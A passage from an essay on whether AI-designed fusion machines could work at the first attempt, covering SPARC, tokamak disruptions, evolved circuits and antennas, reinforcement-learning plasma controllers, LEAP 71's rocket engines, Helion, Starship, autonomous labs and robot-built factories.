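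Two methods that agree are better evidence than one, but the result is sensitive to small errors. If SPARC's plasma holds its heat only 70% as well as the formula predicts, the designers still expect a gain above 2, but not 11. The gain falls so steeply because the plasma partly heats itself. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma with the helium nuclei, so

self-heating ÷ outside heating = Q ÷ 5.

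For every watt of outside heating, the plasma receives 2.2 watts from its own reactions at a gain of 11, but only 0.4 watts at a gain of 2. If the plasma leaks more heat than expected, it cools, produces less fusion power and so heats itself less. The same feedback would help SPARC if its plasma leaks less heat than expected.

The magnets have already been tested. In September 2021 the prototype coil reached its target of 20 tesla, and its measurements mostly matched the models. The models had made similar predictions for normal operation but different ones for a *quench*, in which part of a superconductor warms up, starts to resist the current and heats itself further. To see which predictions were right, the team deliberately caused a quench by cutting off the power supply. At full current the coil stored about 110 megajoules, enough to melt more than 150 kilograms of copper. One corner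 of the coil melted, and the most detailed models had predicted almost exactly how the coil would heat up and where the damage would be.

This is about as good as prediction gets for a new machine, and the engineers still needed the test. Before the corner melted, they had several respectable models that gave different answers. A superintelligence might have known which one to trust. But the engineers, or anyone paying for the magnets, would still have wanted to see that choice confirmed on one coil before ordering eighteen.

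SPARC is less far along than the confidence around it might suggest. In January 2026 CFS expected to deliver the remaining main magnets at a rate of about one every two weeks, which would have completed the set by early September. It had tested thirteen by August, a little behind that pace, and is aiming for a first plasma in 2027.

The company is designing its power plant, ARC, without waiting for the result. It plans to build ARC in Virginia, with an output of about 400 megawatts of electricity. A set of papers on the design appeared in June 2026. The plant's lead engineer says that it will work "if we build" it as intended. That claim covers whether the design is right, but not whether anyone can make the parts or how many attempts they will need. NIF's designers could have made a similar claim about their design in 2009, and they would have been wrong.

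SPARC should test the plasma calculations behind ARC before ARC's designers finish the plant. A gain near 10 would be strong evidence for those calculations. A gain of 2 would be a historic success for SPARC, but ARC's designers would probably have to revise their design. Either way, SPARC will leave much of ARC untested, because it runs in short pulses, makes no tritium and won't give its walls anything like the neutron dose of a power plant.

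### One disruption, step by step

Gain depends mainly on the plasma, but other predictions require combining several kinds of physics. A disruption, the sudden loss of a tokamak's plasma, involves nearly all of them. Control systems, including AI ones, can avoid some disruptions, but SPARC's designers have to assume others will happen.

Suppose a flake of tungsten falls off the wall into the plasma. It radiates heat away and cools the edge, the current shrinks towards the centre, and magnetic islands grow until they overlap. The plasma then loses most of its heat to the wall in about a thousandth of a second or less. How hot the surface gets depends on the time as well as the energy:

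temperature rise ∝ energy per square metre ÷ √time.

One megajoule per square metre delivered in a millisecond heats a tungsten surface by roughly 2,000°C. The same energy delivered in a tenth of a millisecond would heat it about three times as much, enough to melt it, since tungsten melts at about 3,400°C. Whether the wall survives can therefore depend on how quickly the energy arrives, which is very hard to calculate.

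The cold plasma now conducts electricity badly, and its current dies away. In SPARC this could mean losing 8.7 million amperes in a few thousandths of a second. The sudden change drives currents through the metal vessel, and some of the plasma's own current escapes into the wall. A current *I* that runs for a length *L* across a magnetic field *B* feels a force of

F = I × L × B.

A million amperes crossing one metre of wall in a 12-tesla field produces a force of 12 million newtons, about the weight of 1,200 tonnes. SPARC's designers allow for a total force of up to 50 million newtons from the escaping current, and similarly large forces from the currents in the vessel.

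The changing field also warms the superconducting magnets. If one of them quenches, operators have to remove its stored energy quickly, which changes the field again. If the vessel bends or a coil shifts slightly, the machine has a new error field, which makes it easier for islands to lock in later pulses. Any tungsten that melted may leave droplets or loose edges on the wall that could fall into the next plasma.

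Engineers usually calculate these steps with separate codes, each of which takes its input from the one before. If four codes in a row each overestimate by 10%, the final figure is about 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Engineers can allow for that kind of error with a margin, but it is harder to allow for a later step that affects an earlier one. For example, when a current bends a wall, the bending can change the current's path, and codes run one after another will miss this effect entirely.

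A precaution against one kind of damage can also affect another. Operators can inject gas or frozen pellets into a failing plasma so that it gives off its heat as light in all directions instead of scorching one spot. But this also cools the plasma faster. If the plasma's current then fades too quickly, it induces stronger currents in the vessel. If it fades too slowly, the plasma has time to drift into the wall, and more of its current flows into the wall. The injection has to limit the heat damage as well as the forces that both of these currents produce.

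The least certain step involves *runaway electrons*. As the current collapses, it creates a strong electric field, which can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. They knock other electrons up to similar speeds, and the resulting beam can burn a hole in the wall. Using one set of codes, SPARC's designers calculated that much of the plasma current would turn into such a beam if none of the first fast electrons escaped. Another code predicted that about 80% of them would escape.

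Because SPARC will start at low power, its first disruptions should be mild. With half the current and half the field, the forces are a quarter as large, and engineers can check their structural codes before risking the full load. Runaway electrons don't scale so conveniently. By a common estimate, each fast electron at the start can multiply by a factor of about

e^(2.5 × current in millions of amperes).

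Doubling the current from 4.35 to 8.7 million amperes raises this factor from about 50,000 to nearly 3 billion, so a safe test at half current would be weak evidence of safety at full current.

SPARC's designers have therefore proposed an extra coil that needs no power supply or advance warning. The collapse of the plasma current would drive a current through the coil, whose uneven field should scatter the fast electrons before they can multiply. This is the kind of precaution Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, because it should help whichever code is right about the electrons, though the designers still had to calculate how well the coil would scatter them.

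## What happened when computer-generated designs were built

People have built and tested a few devices that software designed with little human help. Most worked at the first attempt. All were much simpler than a reactor, but they show what tends to go wrong when computer-generated designs are built.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex designed an electronic circuit with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidate designs and favours the better ones. A computer tested each candidate by loading it onto a real reprogrammable chip and measuring what it did, without any simulation (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

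The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using up to 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast for the job, and many people thought it couldn't be done. With 50 candidates in each generation and five seconds for each test, 5,000 generations took

50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 14.5 days.

The best circuit worked perfectly and needed only 32 cells. Some of those cells were not wired to the output, even indirectly, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Human designers try to avoid such effects, and a simulation of ideal logic cells would have omitted them.

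The algorithm had no information about manufacturing and needed none, because it scored only finished hardware. But this made the circuit hard to copy. In this paper, Thompson moved it only to another part of the same chip, although people often retell the story as if it had failed on every other chip. Its score fell by about 7% after the move. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new place, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. The circuit also made mistakes outside the 10°C temperature range in which it had evolved, which Thompson checked with a 60-watt light bulb and by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

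Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. Gallegos and colleagues similarly optimised stellarator coils against fifty sets of random errors, but they had to guess what the errors would look like, whereas tests on chips would include the actual errors. Nobody can test 250,000 reactors this way, but operators could use the same kind of search to tune the adjustable coils of an existing reactor.

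### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed an antenna for three satellites, each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed it with an evolutionary algorithm that ran entirely in simulation. Each candidate was a list of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A physics program calculated how the resulting antenna would send and receive signals, and the algorithm kept the best candidates.

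The team first chose an antenna with four identical branching arms, which met its specification. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* also records that NASA changed the mission's requirements during testing for flight. The satellites would now fly in a much lower orbit and needed some signal directly along the antenna's axis, where the symmetry of the four arms left a blind spot.

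The team switched to an antenna with a single arm. They also limited the algorithm to unbranched designs, because branching antennas had been difficult to make precisely enough. The new antenna was ready within about four weeks. It passed its ground tests, went into space in March 2006 and worked throughout the mission.

The evolved antenna was also better than the one a contractor had designed by conventional methods. Two evolved antennas on a satellite reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two of the contractor's. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, and the conventional one took about five.

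Antennas suit this approach because physicists know the laws of electromagnetism very well, and a program can apply them quickly to a bent wire. Even so, for a later satellite antenna, the team set the algorithm's target signal about 6% above the specification, because "simulation is never completely accurate". The search, which could try up to 25 million designs, found only one that beat the specification. The team refined that design with a more accurate program and built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

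### A controller for a tokamak

The most relevant computer-generated design for fusion was a controller for an existing machine. A tokamak plasma that is taller than it is wide holds its heat better, but it tends to drift up or down into the wall, so a control system has to keep correcting the currents in the coils. Engineers usually combine several controllers and have to redesign much of the system when they want a new plasma shape.

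In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs a tokamak called TCV with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The network received measurements from the machine and set the voltages for all 19 control coils ten thousand times a second.

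The team trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to score higher. Training used up to 5,000 copies of a plasma simulator at once and usually took one to three days. The team then ran the controller on the TCV tokamak without further tuning. In a test that included several changes of shape, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, better than the team's goal of 2 centimetres. In another, the controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

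Success depended on a lot of information about the hardware. The team measured the delays and noise in TCV's sensors and the errors in its power supplies, and added them to the simulator. They varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile over the ranges seen in earlier experiments. They also penalised the network for entering conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. For example, a power supply could stick at zero when the current in its coil changed direction, and with a suitable penalty the network learned to apply more voltage at that moment.

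Degrave and colleagues suggest that the method could be used to evaluate tokamak designs before anyone builds them. It could show whether proposed coils have enough power to control a simulated plasma. But TCV had been running for about thirty years, whereas the designers of a new machine would have no record of which of its power supplies stick.

A follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), shows how misleading a simulator can be. It compared three controllers on the simple task of holding one plasma shape for a second.

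| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Improved training and stricter scoring | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

Better training reduced the error both in simulation and in the real experiment. Stricter scoring then halved the simulated error but increased the real error by about 24%. One possible reason is that the plasma's resistance in that experiment was near the edge of the range used in training. The table compares single experiments, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the result is what we would expect from Reed's argument about imperfect tests, and Tracey and colleagues warn that this kind of training tends to fit the simulator's mistakes.

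Researchers have since tried the approach on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that holds the plasma in one chosen shape. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to follow changing shapes while a random 30% of its magnetic sensors were missing. In simulation, its average error was about 2 centimetres for a shape not used in training and up to 5 centimetres for extreme shapes. It then controlled the real machine's coils during two changes of shape, but Sorokin and colleagues describe this result only as qualitative.

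A controller that works with missing sensors would be useful in a power plant, where neutrons would probably destroy many of the sensors inside the vessel. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, give this as one reason for their design, which they tested on TCV. Their neural network chooses only the target currents for the coils that shape the plasma. Conventional controllers produce those currents, keep the plasma in place and enforce the machine's limits. This system was more accurate than TCV's standard way of preparing an experiment.

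Several members of this team also worked on the 2022 controller. Four years of experience led them to give the network less control, and they now list the move from simulation to reality and the need to protect the machine as concerns about letting a single trained network do everything. Other work has stayed in simulation. *Praxist* (2026), for example, describes a controller for a simulated machine resembling MAST-U, a British tokamak. The controller closely resembles the one MAST-U used in 2022 and 2023, but corrects seven features of the plasma's shape and position instead of four.

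### Rocket engines from a set of rules

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has gone furthest in generating whole machines. Its engineers write rules for physics, design and manufacturing by hand, partly from about 120 academic papers, into software called Noyron, which is not a language model. To design a rocket engine, a user enters the thrust, propellants and chamber pressure, and Noyron produces a shape ready for a 3D printer, along with predictions of the engine's temperatures and pressures.

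The first engine was made of copper and had a thrust of 5 kilonewtons, enough to lift about half a tonne. Two weeks before manufacturing, the company changed the propellants to kerosene and liquid oxygen, and Noyron redesigned the engine. A reporter watched the first test in England in June 2024. According to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024), the engine fired for 3.5 seconds and later for 12 seconds, long enough to reach steady operation. An inspection afterwards found no damage. Airborne Engineering, which ran the test site, confirms the 12-second burn.

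But the engine needed a full day of human work before it fired. Its cooling channels were as narrow as 0.8 millimetres, and nobody had scanned them for leftover printing powder. The engineers put the combustion chamber in an ultrasonic bath, which turned yellow, probably from cutting fluid that could have ignited on contact with liquid oxygen. Specks of loose metal also came out. The machinists had run out of time to finish some of the inner surfaces.

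The team then pushed nitrogen through the cold engine to check Noyron's predictions. Even with the valve fully open, the flow was 13% below target, because the channels resisted it more than the model had predicted. In a second test, the flow came within about 2% of the target, perhaps because the first test had cleared out debris. The engineers thought rough channel walls were the most likely cause of the extra resistance, and LEAP 71 planned to change the channels in later engines.

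The conversations on the day gave good examples of process knowledge. A student engineer from the University of Sheffield explained that some outlets were at 105 degrees, and that making them exactly 90 degrees would have halved the machining time without much effect on performance. Josefine Lissner, the company's co-founder, said she had followed advice to print every hole 10% too small, so someone had to machine them all. If she had known how the workshop made the threads, she could have left some at full size. LEAP 71 can add these rules to Noyron and apply them to every later engine, but somebody first had to make an engine and talk to the machinist.

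LEAP 71 has since built harder designs, including an aerospike engine, which has a central spike instead of the usual bell-shaped nozzle. The spike is difficult to cool because hot gas surrounds it. The company's 5-kilonewton version also fired on the first attempt, according to Fraunhofer ILT, a German research institute that heat-treated the metal.

Two methane-burning engines with four times the thrust followed. They went from specification to firing in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. The conventional engine ran steadily. The aerospike reached full pressure, but problems during start-up limited the team to one firing. Engine start-up, like a tokamak disruption, involves rapid changes that are harder to predict than steady running.

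In March 2026 LEAP 71 announced an aerospike engine ten times as powerful. Its manufacturer printed the metre-tall engine as one piece of nickel alloy in 289 hours and says the first attempt succeeded, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*. This was a success only in manufacturing, as the engine had yet to be fired. Aspire Space (2026), the intended customer, said at the time that it would be fired later in the year, and no result appears to be public yet.

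Despite Noyron's good record of first firings, another customer, The Exploration Company, will still put every design through its usual checks and tests, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*. The company has licensed the software for five years, and its chief executive expects it to help them explore more designs and move faster from one test campaign to the next.

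### Language models as engineers

Noyron can design only the kinds of object for which someone has written rules. Language models are more general, but there is much less evidence about what happens when their designs are built.

In April 2025 Toby Simonds connected several language models to a simulator of the large model rockets that students and hobbyists fly. The language models had to design rockets that would reach a chosen height or land at a chosen spot. They knew a good deal about rocketry but made poor use of the simulator's feedback and did worse than human experts. Simonds then trained a small model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and it beat both the larger models and the experts. The designs were tested in a simulator, so this result has the same weakness as the strictly scored TCV controller.

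Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had worked in manufacturing, ran a different test in the same month. He asked leading models to plan how to machine a simple brass part, and judged the plans from experience, without making the part. Most models misread obvious features of the part. Even the best model proposed ways of holding the metal that would have let it bend or vibrate against the cutting tool.

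Both tests used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The difference between the tasks is more informative. A simulator can grade millions of rocket designs automatically, which makes it easy to train a model on them. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to grade machining plans, because many causes of failure depend on the particular workshop.

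### Why the first builds worked

The four main cases compare as follows.

| What the software produced | Manufacturing or hardware information it used | First result | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | None, but it tested every candidate on the real chip | Worked on that part of the chip | 100 more generations after a move |
| ST5 antenna | Little at first, then a ban on branches | Met the original specification | New design for a new orbit |
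| TCV controller | Measured delays, noise and power-supply faults | Worked without retuning | Later versions changed the training, and one gave the network a smaller role |
| LEAP 71's first engine | Rules for 3D printing, few for machining | Fired twice without damage | Cleaning on the day, then new cooling channels |

A plausible rule is that a first build succeeds when the physics is well understood, the software accounts for the manufacturing method, and the part is small. The antenna and the rocket engine fit this rule fairly well. But none of the four cases involved a large object or poorly understood physics, so we can't tell from them which of the conditions matter.

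Whether the first build works seems to depend much more on how accurately physicists can model the machine than on its size. The National Ignition Facility's fuel capsules are tiny, but they failed for years, largely because the simulations were wrong. Wendelstein 7-X is enormous, but its magnetic field worked because physicists could calculate it accurately and the builders kept to the tolerances. Size has more effect on how long a failure takes to fix. LEAP 71 can print another engine in days or weeks, but the builders of a stellarator might need years to replace a coil.

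Manufacturing rules also seem to have affected how much effort the first build took more than whether it worked. The branching antenna met its specification even though the workshop struggled to make it, and the rocket engine fired even though some of its surfaces were unfinished. In both cases, skilled people made up for what the software lacked. A larger or more complicated machine would have more of these gaps, and some might appear only after assembly.

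Published cases also give too favourable a picture. Companies have little reason to announce engines that explode, and researchers are less likely to write up a controller that never worked. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all first builds succeed, and that people publish 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Then 80% of the published first builds would be successes. This bias may affect the reports on LEAP 71's engines, most of which come from the company, its partners or the trade press. The reporter's account of the first test is more convincing because the reporter was there before anyone knew whether the engine would work.

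Some parts of a fusion machine nearly meet the conditions. Engineers can calculate a magnet's field very accurately and test each coil before installing it, although coils are large. Cooling parts may be the best candidates for a generator like Noyron. LEAP 71's 5-kilonewton aerospike is made of a copper-chromium-zirconium alloy, and ITER uses the same kind of alloy to carry heat away from its plasma-facing surfaces. A company could print many versions of such a part and test them with an electron beam or hot gas.

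Even a successful test of that kind would not show how a design holds up over a long life. LEAP 71's first engine ran for 15.5 seconds in total, and a TCV experiment lasts one or two seconds. The cooling parts of a power plant would have to work for months or years while neutrons damaged the metal. The plasma also does not meet the first condition, because the methods for predicting how much heat it will lose have not yet been checked in a magnetic confinement machine with net energy gain. A controller that corrects the plasma's shape thousands of times a second cannot compensate for a machine that is too small to hold its heat.

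## How fast physical trial and error could become

If a finished reactor turns out to be too small to hold its heat, its owners have to build another, and how much the failure matters depends on how soon the next one can run. For a project that needs *N* rounds, one after another,

total time = N × (design time + build time + test time).

The table applies this to three objects, using invented figures. Each attempt at the small part has a 10% chance of working, so success takes ten rounds on average. The chance is 20% for the magnet and one in three for the reactor.

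| | Small metal part | Large magnet | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design + build + test | 2 + 3 + 1 days | 2 + 5 + 1 months | 2 + 5 + 2 years |
| Average number of rounds | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Average total | 60 days | 40 months | 27 years |
| With instant design | 40 days | 30 months | 21 years |
| And twice the chance of success | 20 days | 15 months | 10.5 years |
| And three different versions per round | 8 days | 8 months | 7.3 years |

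Instant design cuts the project's time by only a fifth to a third. Doubling the chance of success then halves the remaining time, much as in the earlier example of five cycles. Building three versions per round instead of one raises the chance that at least one reactor works from two in three to 26 in 27. The project then needs little more than one round on average, and only faster building or testing can shorten it much further.

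Three versions cost about three times as much as one. Like steels tested together, they help only if they don't share a fault. The table also leaves out that engineers learn from each failure, so their later attempts should have better odds, and that they can save time by starting to build the next machine before they finish testing the last.

Trial and error also goes faster when engineers find each fault in the smallest object that shows it. A weak weld sets the work back by days if it turns up in a sample and perhaps by years if it turns up in a finished reactor. *Engineering hardware for extreme scales* (Bezdjian, 2026) describes how the fusion company Helion tries to catch faults early. Its magnets load their materials so suddenly that there is often no data on how the materials will behave. The engineers therefore test small samples first, then full-scale magnets, and only then run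 the whole machine under the same conditions.

### Helion's seven machines

Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes the merged plasma with magnets, and aims to draw electricity directly from the plasma as it expands. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* quotes Troy Carter of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who says this approach needs simpler and cheaper magnets than a tokamak. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, said in a company announcement (Helion, 2026) that the surest way to commercial fusion is "building, learning and iterating as quickly as possible".

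The company counts seven prototypes. That count includes an older experiment at the University of Washington, according to Helion's *Engineered for power generation*. Since its founding in 2013, Helion has completed four machines, which Helion's *Why we build* dates to 2014, 2018, 2020 and 2024. They came about 3.3 years apart on average, which is very fast for fusion. The 2020 machine, Trenta, reached 100 million degrees Celsius, and its successor, Polaris, reached 150 million. Helion says a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*

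Helion's forecasts have been much less reliable than its construction. In 2015 Kirtley expected net energy gain within three years. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*, when a reporter asked in 2023 whether the company had achieved it, a representative declined to answer but said the forecast had assumed faster fundraising. Slow fundraising is a fair explanation for the first miss, but not for the next one. In 2021, when Helion closed a $500 million funding round, Kirtley told Wesoff, a reporter at Canary Media, that the company planned to build a machine able to demonstrate net electricity by 2024.

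Polaris made its first plasma in 2024, so Helion built the machine roughly on time. But the company has published no result showing net electricity, and Neuhauser reports that it has lowered its stated goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

In 2023 Helion forecast that its first power plant, Orion, would start up in 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts within a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup says its first fusion plant is five years away* (2023). Helion now expects full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

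Helion seems to have predicted the building time well but underestimated the testing time. Testing a fusion machine involves years of adjusting it. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, says in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* (Becker, 2025) that fusion experiments take 10 to 15 years from their start to get near their best performance. His experience comes mostly from large public machines with many purposes, and a company with a single goal should be quicker. But even two or three years of adjustment per machine would double the length of Helion's rounds if it waited for the results before building the next machine. Helion isn't waiting, since its next machine, Orion, is already under construction.

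Some physicists think no number of rounds will be enough. John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together so violently causes instabilities that destroy the magnetic field holding them. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits to being on the pessimistic side. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on dated models and that the pulses are too short for many of the instabilities to grow. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Helion publishes very little about its plasma.

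If Slough is right, the chance of success in each round is close to zero, and building faster would only produce more failures. A superintelligence with access to Helion's measurements might be able to tell whether the instabilities have time to grow, which could save more time than building the next machine faster.

### Starship

SpaceX has taken physical trial and error further than any fusion company, with a much larger budget. Its Starship, a 124-metre rocket meant to be fully reusable, first flew in April 2023 and had flown 15 times by mid-November 2026, about once every three months. Hively (2026), in *How many SpaceX Starship rocket tests have failed?*, counts between 4 and 11 failures in the first 14 launches, depending on how failure is defined.

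Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, in September 2026, partly because SpaceX had deliberately kept many of the earlier flights just short of orbit. On the next flight the launch tower caught the returning spacecraft for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight, although the tower had caught three earlier boosters. The company said that an engine burn had ended early because too little fuel was left, and that it was still investigating why, according to Rediff's *SpaceX makes history, catches Starship returning from orbit* (2026).

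SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by the time it prepared to sell shares in 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. That is around $1 billion per flight, though the money also paid for factories, launch pads and ground tests. The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* reports that the company spent $3 billion on the programme's research and development in 2025.

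SpaceX can fly a Starship about every three months, even though building one from nothing takes longer, because its production line has several vehicles under construction at once. But a lesson from one flight may come too late to change the next vehicle. A fusion company could run a similar line for magnets, but would need a great deal of money to do it for whole reactors. Fourteen rounds took SpaceX less than three and a half years, and would take about 47 years at the average interval between Helion's machines.

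SpaceX could also keep funding Starship through repeated explosions because its other rockets and its satellite internet business brought in money. The US government cancelled NCSX for cost overruns alone, before the machine ever ran. A superintelligence that planned to learn from ten failed reactors would need a sponsor willing to pay for all of them.

### Laboratories that run themselves

A round of trial and error is much shorter when the object being tested is a few grams of powder or a drop of liquid, and AI systems already run some of these rounds. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GNoME, an AI model for finding new crystals, had proposed 2.2 million new structures. According to calculations, about 380,000 of them were stable, meaning they wouldn't break down into other known compounds.

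On the same day, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory built to make such predicted materials. Software chose a recipe, robots mixed the powders and heated them in a furnace, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If the result was poor, the software tried another recipe. In 17 days A-Lab tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and the team reported making 41 of its 58 target compounds.

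Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The calculations assumed that different metals would occupy separate, regular places in each crystal, but similar metals often share places at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look very similar, and the automatic analysis wasn't careful enough to tell them apart.

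Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. GNoME met similar criticism from Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined a selection of its predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. DeepMind could point to 736 of GNoME's structures that other laboratories had made independently, which shows that many of the predictions were physically sound, though not that they were useful.

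A-Lab's robots worked quickly, but the mistakes were in the predictions and in the reading of the results, so a faster lab would only have produced wrong answers sooner. The critics found most of the problems by analyzing existing data more carefully, which is a reason for optimism about what a superintelligence could do.

Later projects have chosen goals that are easier to check, such as cost or power output.

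| Project | Experiments | Reported gain | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRESt, a materials laboratory at MIT (2025) | 3,500 tests covering more than 900 mixtures, in three months | A fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium | Set the goal and helped to fix problems |
| Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents at Stanford (2025) | 92 small antibody-like proteins | Two bound better to newer coronavirus variants | All the laboratory work |
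| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory (2026) | More than 36,000 reactions in six rounds | 40% lower cost of making a protein without living cells | Prepared and loaded materials, and supervised |

In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported a way to speed up measurements in automated chemistry experiments. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and took one reading. The new system changed the mixture continuously as it flowed through a thin tube and took a reading every half-second. It collected at least ten times as much data on how to make quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays.

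GPT-5's project is the best example of how running experiments in parallel saves time. It ran six rounds averaging about 6,000 reactions each, which would have taken almost a century at one reaction a day. But the rounds had to run in sequence, because the system used the results of each to choose the next, and the gain was useful but not spectacular. The human work is mostly moving and loading things, which better robots should be able to take over.

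Fusion developers could use such laboratories to improve superconducting tape, welding settings or the composition of steel. A promising new steel might take an afternoon to make, but it would then have to wait its turn for irradiation, which could last years. Operators of an existing tokamak can try several plasma settings in a day, but only one at a time.

### Robots that build factories

A superintelligence could speed up building more if it also had robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought consider what would happen if AI could do all mental work and robots could build more robots and factories. They expect this to happen in three stages.

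At first, AI would direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With today's physical technology, the system of factories and robots could copy itself about once a year. Eventually, machines built on the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

A rough calculation supports the middle figure. Suppose a country's buildings and equipment are worth three years of its output, which is typical of rich countries. If robots supplied all the labour and the country put its entire output into more buildings, equipment and robots, the total would double in

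0.69 × 3 years ≈ 2.1 years.

Doubling in one year would require the same equipment to produce about twice as much. That seems possible, since many factories stand idle at night and much of the existing capital is housing, which robots don't need. But the calculation assumes that people consume nothing and that the economy can expand everything it needs at the same rate. A slightly more cautious estimate, from a forum discussion, gives robot numbers a time constant of two to three years, which means doubling every 1.4 to 2.1 years if growth is steadily exponential. According to the same discussion, the entire industrial chain must double too, including the mines, steelworks and chip factories.

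Damon Binder's doubling time of weeks for solar power is much shorter, but it applies to a minimal system that he designed himself, according to Epoch AI. Energy sets one limit on how fast such a system can grow. If it uses all its electricity to make more of itself, then at best

doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time,

where the payback time is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. For ordinary panels in a sunny place this is somewhere around a year, so they could double in about eight months. To double in eight weeks, a system would have to pay back its energy in about twelve. It would therefore have to use much less energy-intensive material than today's solar farms do.

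Both estimates assume that the robots already work and that growth starts from what exists. If a million robots doubled in number every year, they would take ten years to become a billion, and for the first few years the world's industry would look much as it does now.

One reactor, however, needs thousands of good robots rather than a billion. Robots could work 168 hours a week, while a person works about 40. If labour were the only limit on construction, the table's five-year build would take about 14 months, and each round, with instant design and two years of testing, would take a little over three years instead of seven. Construction would take longer in practice, because concrete has to set and welds have to cool no matter how many robots are available. A larger industry would also make it affordable to build ten different reactors at once.

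### Practising on easier buildings

Robots would first have to learn construction. One forum proposal would have them build millions of easier things before attempting a fusion reactor. They would begin by imitating recordings of people at work, then improve by practising on real tasks and in a simulator trained on robots' own experience. People would still choose the type of reactor and divide up the work. They might ask one system to design the building for the power supply, and others to order the superconducting wire, wind the magnets and machine the cases. After watching engineers build a prototype stellarator, the robots could build the next one largely by themselves.

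This deals with part of the process knowledge problem, because bolting, lifting and welding are much the same in a warehouse as in a reactor hall. It would also let the robots make their early mistakes where mistakes do little damage.

A critic in the same discussion objected that no building is quite ordinary. The power supply might need shielding because sensitive electronics are next door, or a steep roof because the site gets heavy snow. Builders also revise a specification as they find out what doesn't fit. A robot that copied the prototype exactly would make parts that had turned out to be unnecessary, and would use cable twice as thick as needed because the right grade had been out of stock when the prototype was built. The critic expected such a system to get its first ten or so projects badly wrong and then become mostly competent.

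Similarly, if the simulator learned only from cameras, it could not predict radiation readings, and a robot practising in it might find tricks that work only in the simulation. The proposal's author suggested having the simulator estimate its own confidence, so that robots learn less from its doubtful predictions. The critic answered that AI systems can be confidently wrong.

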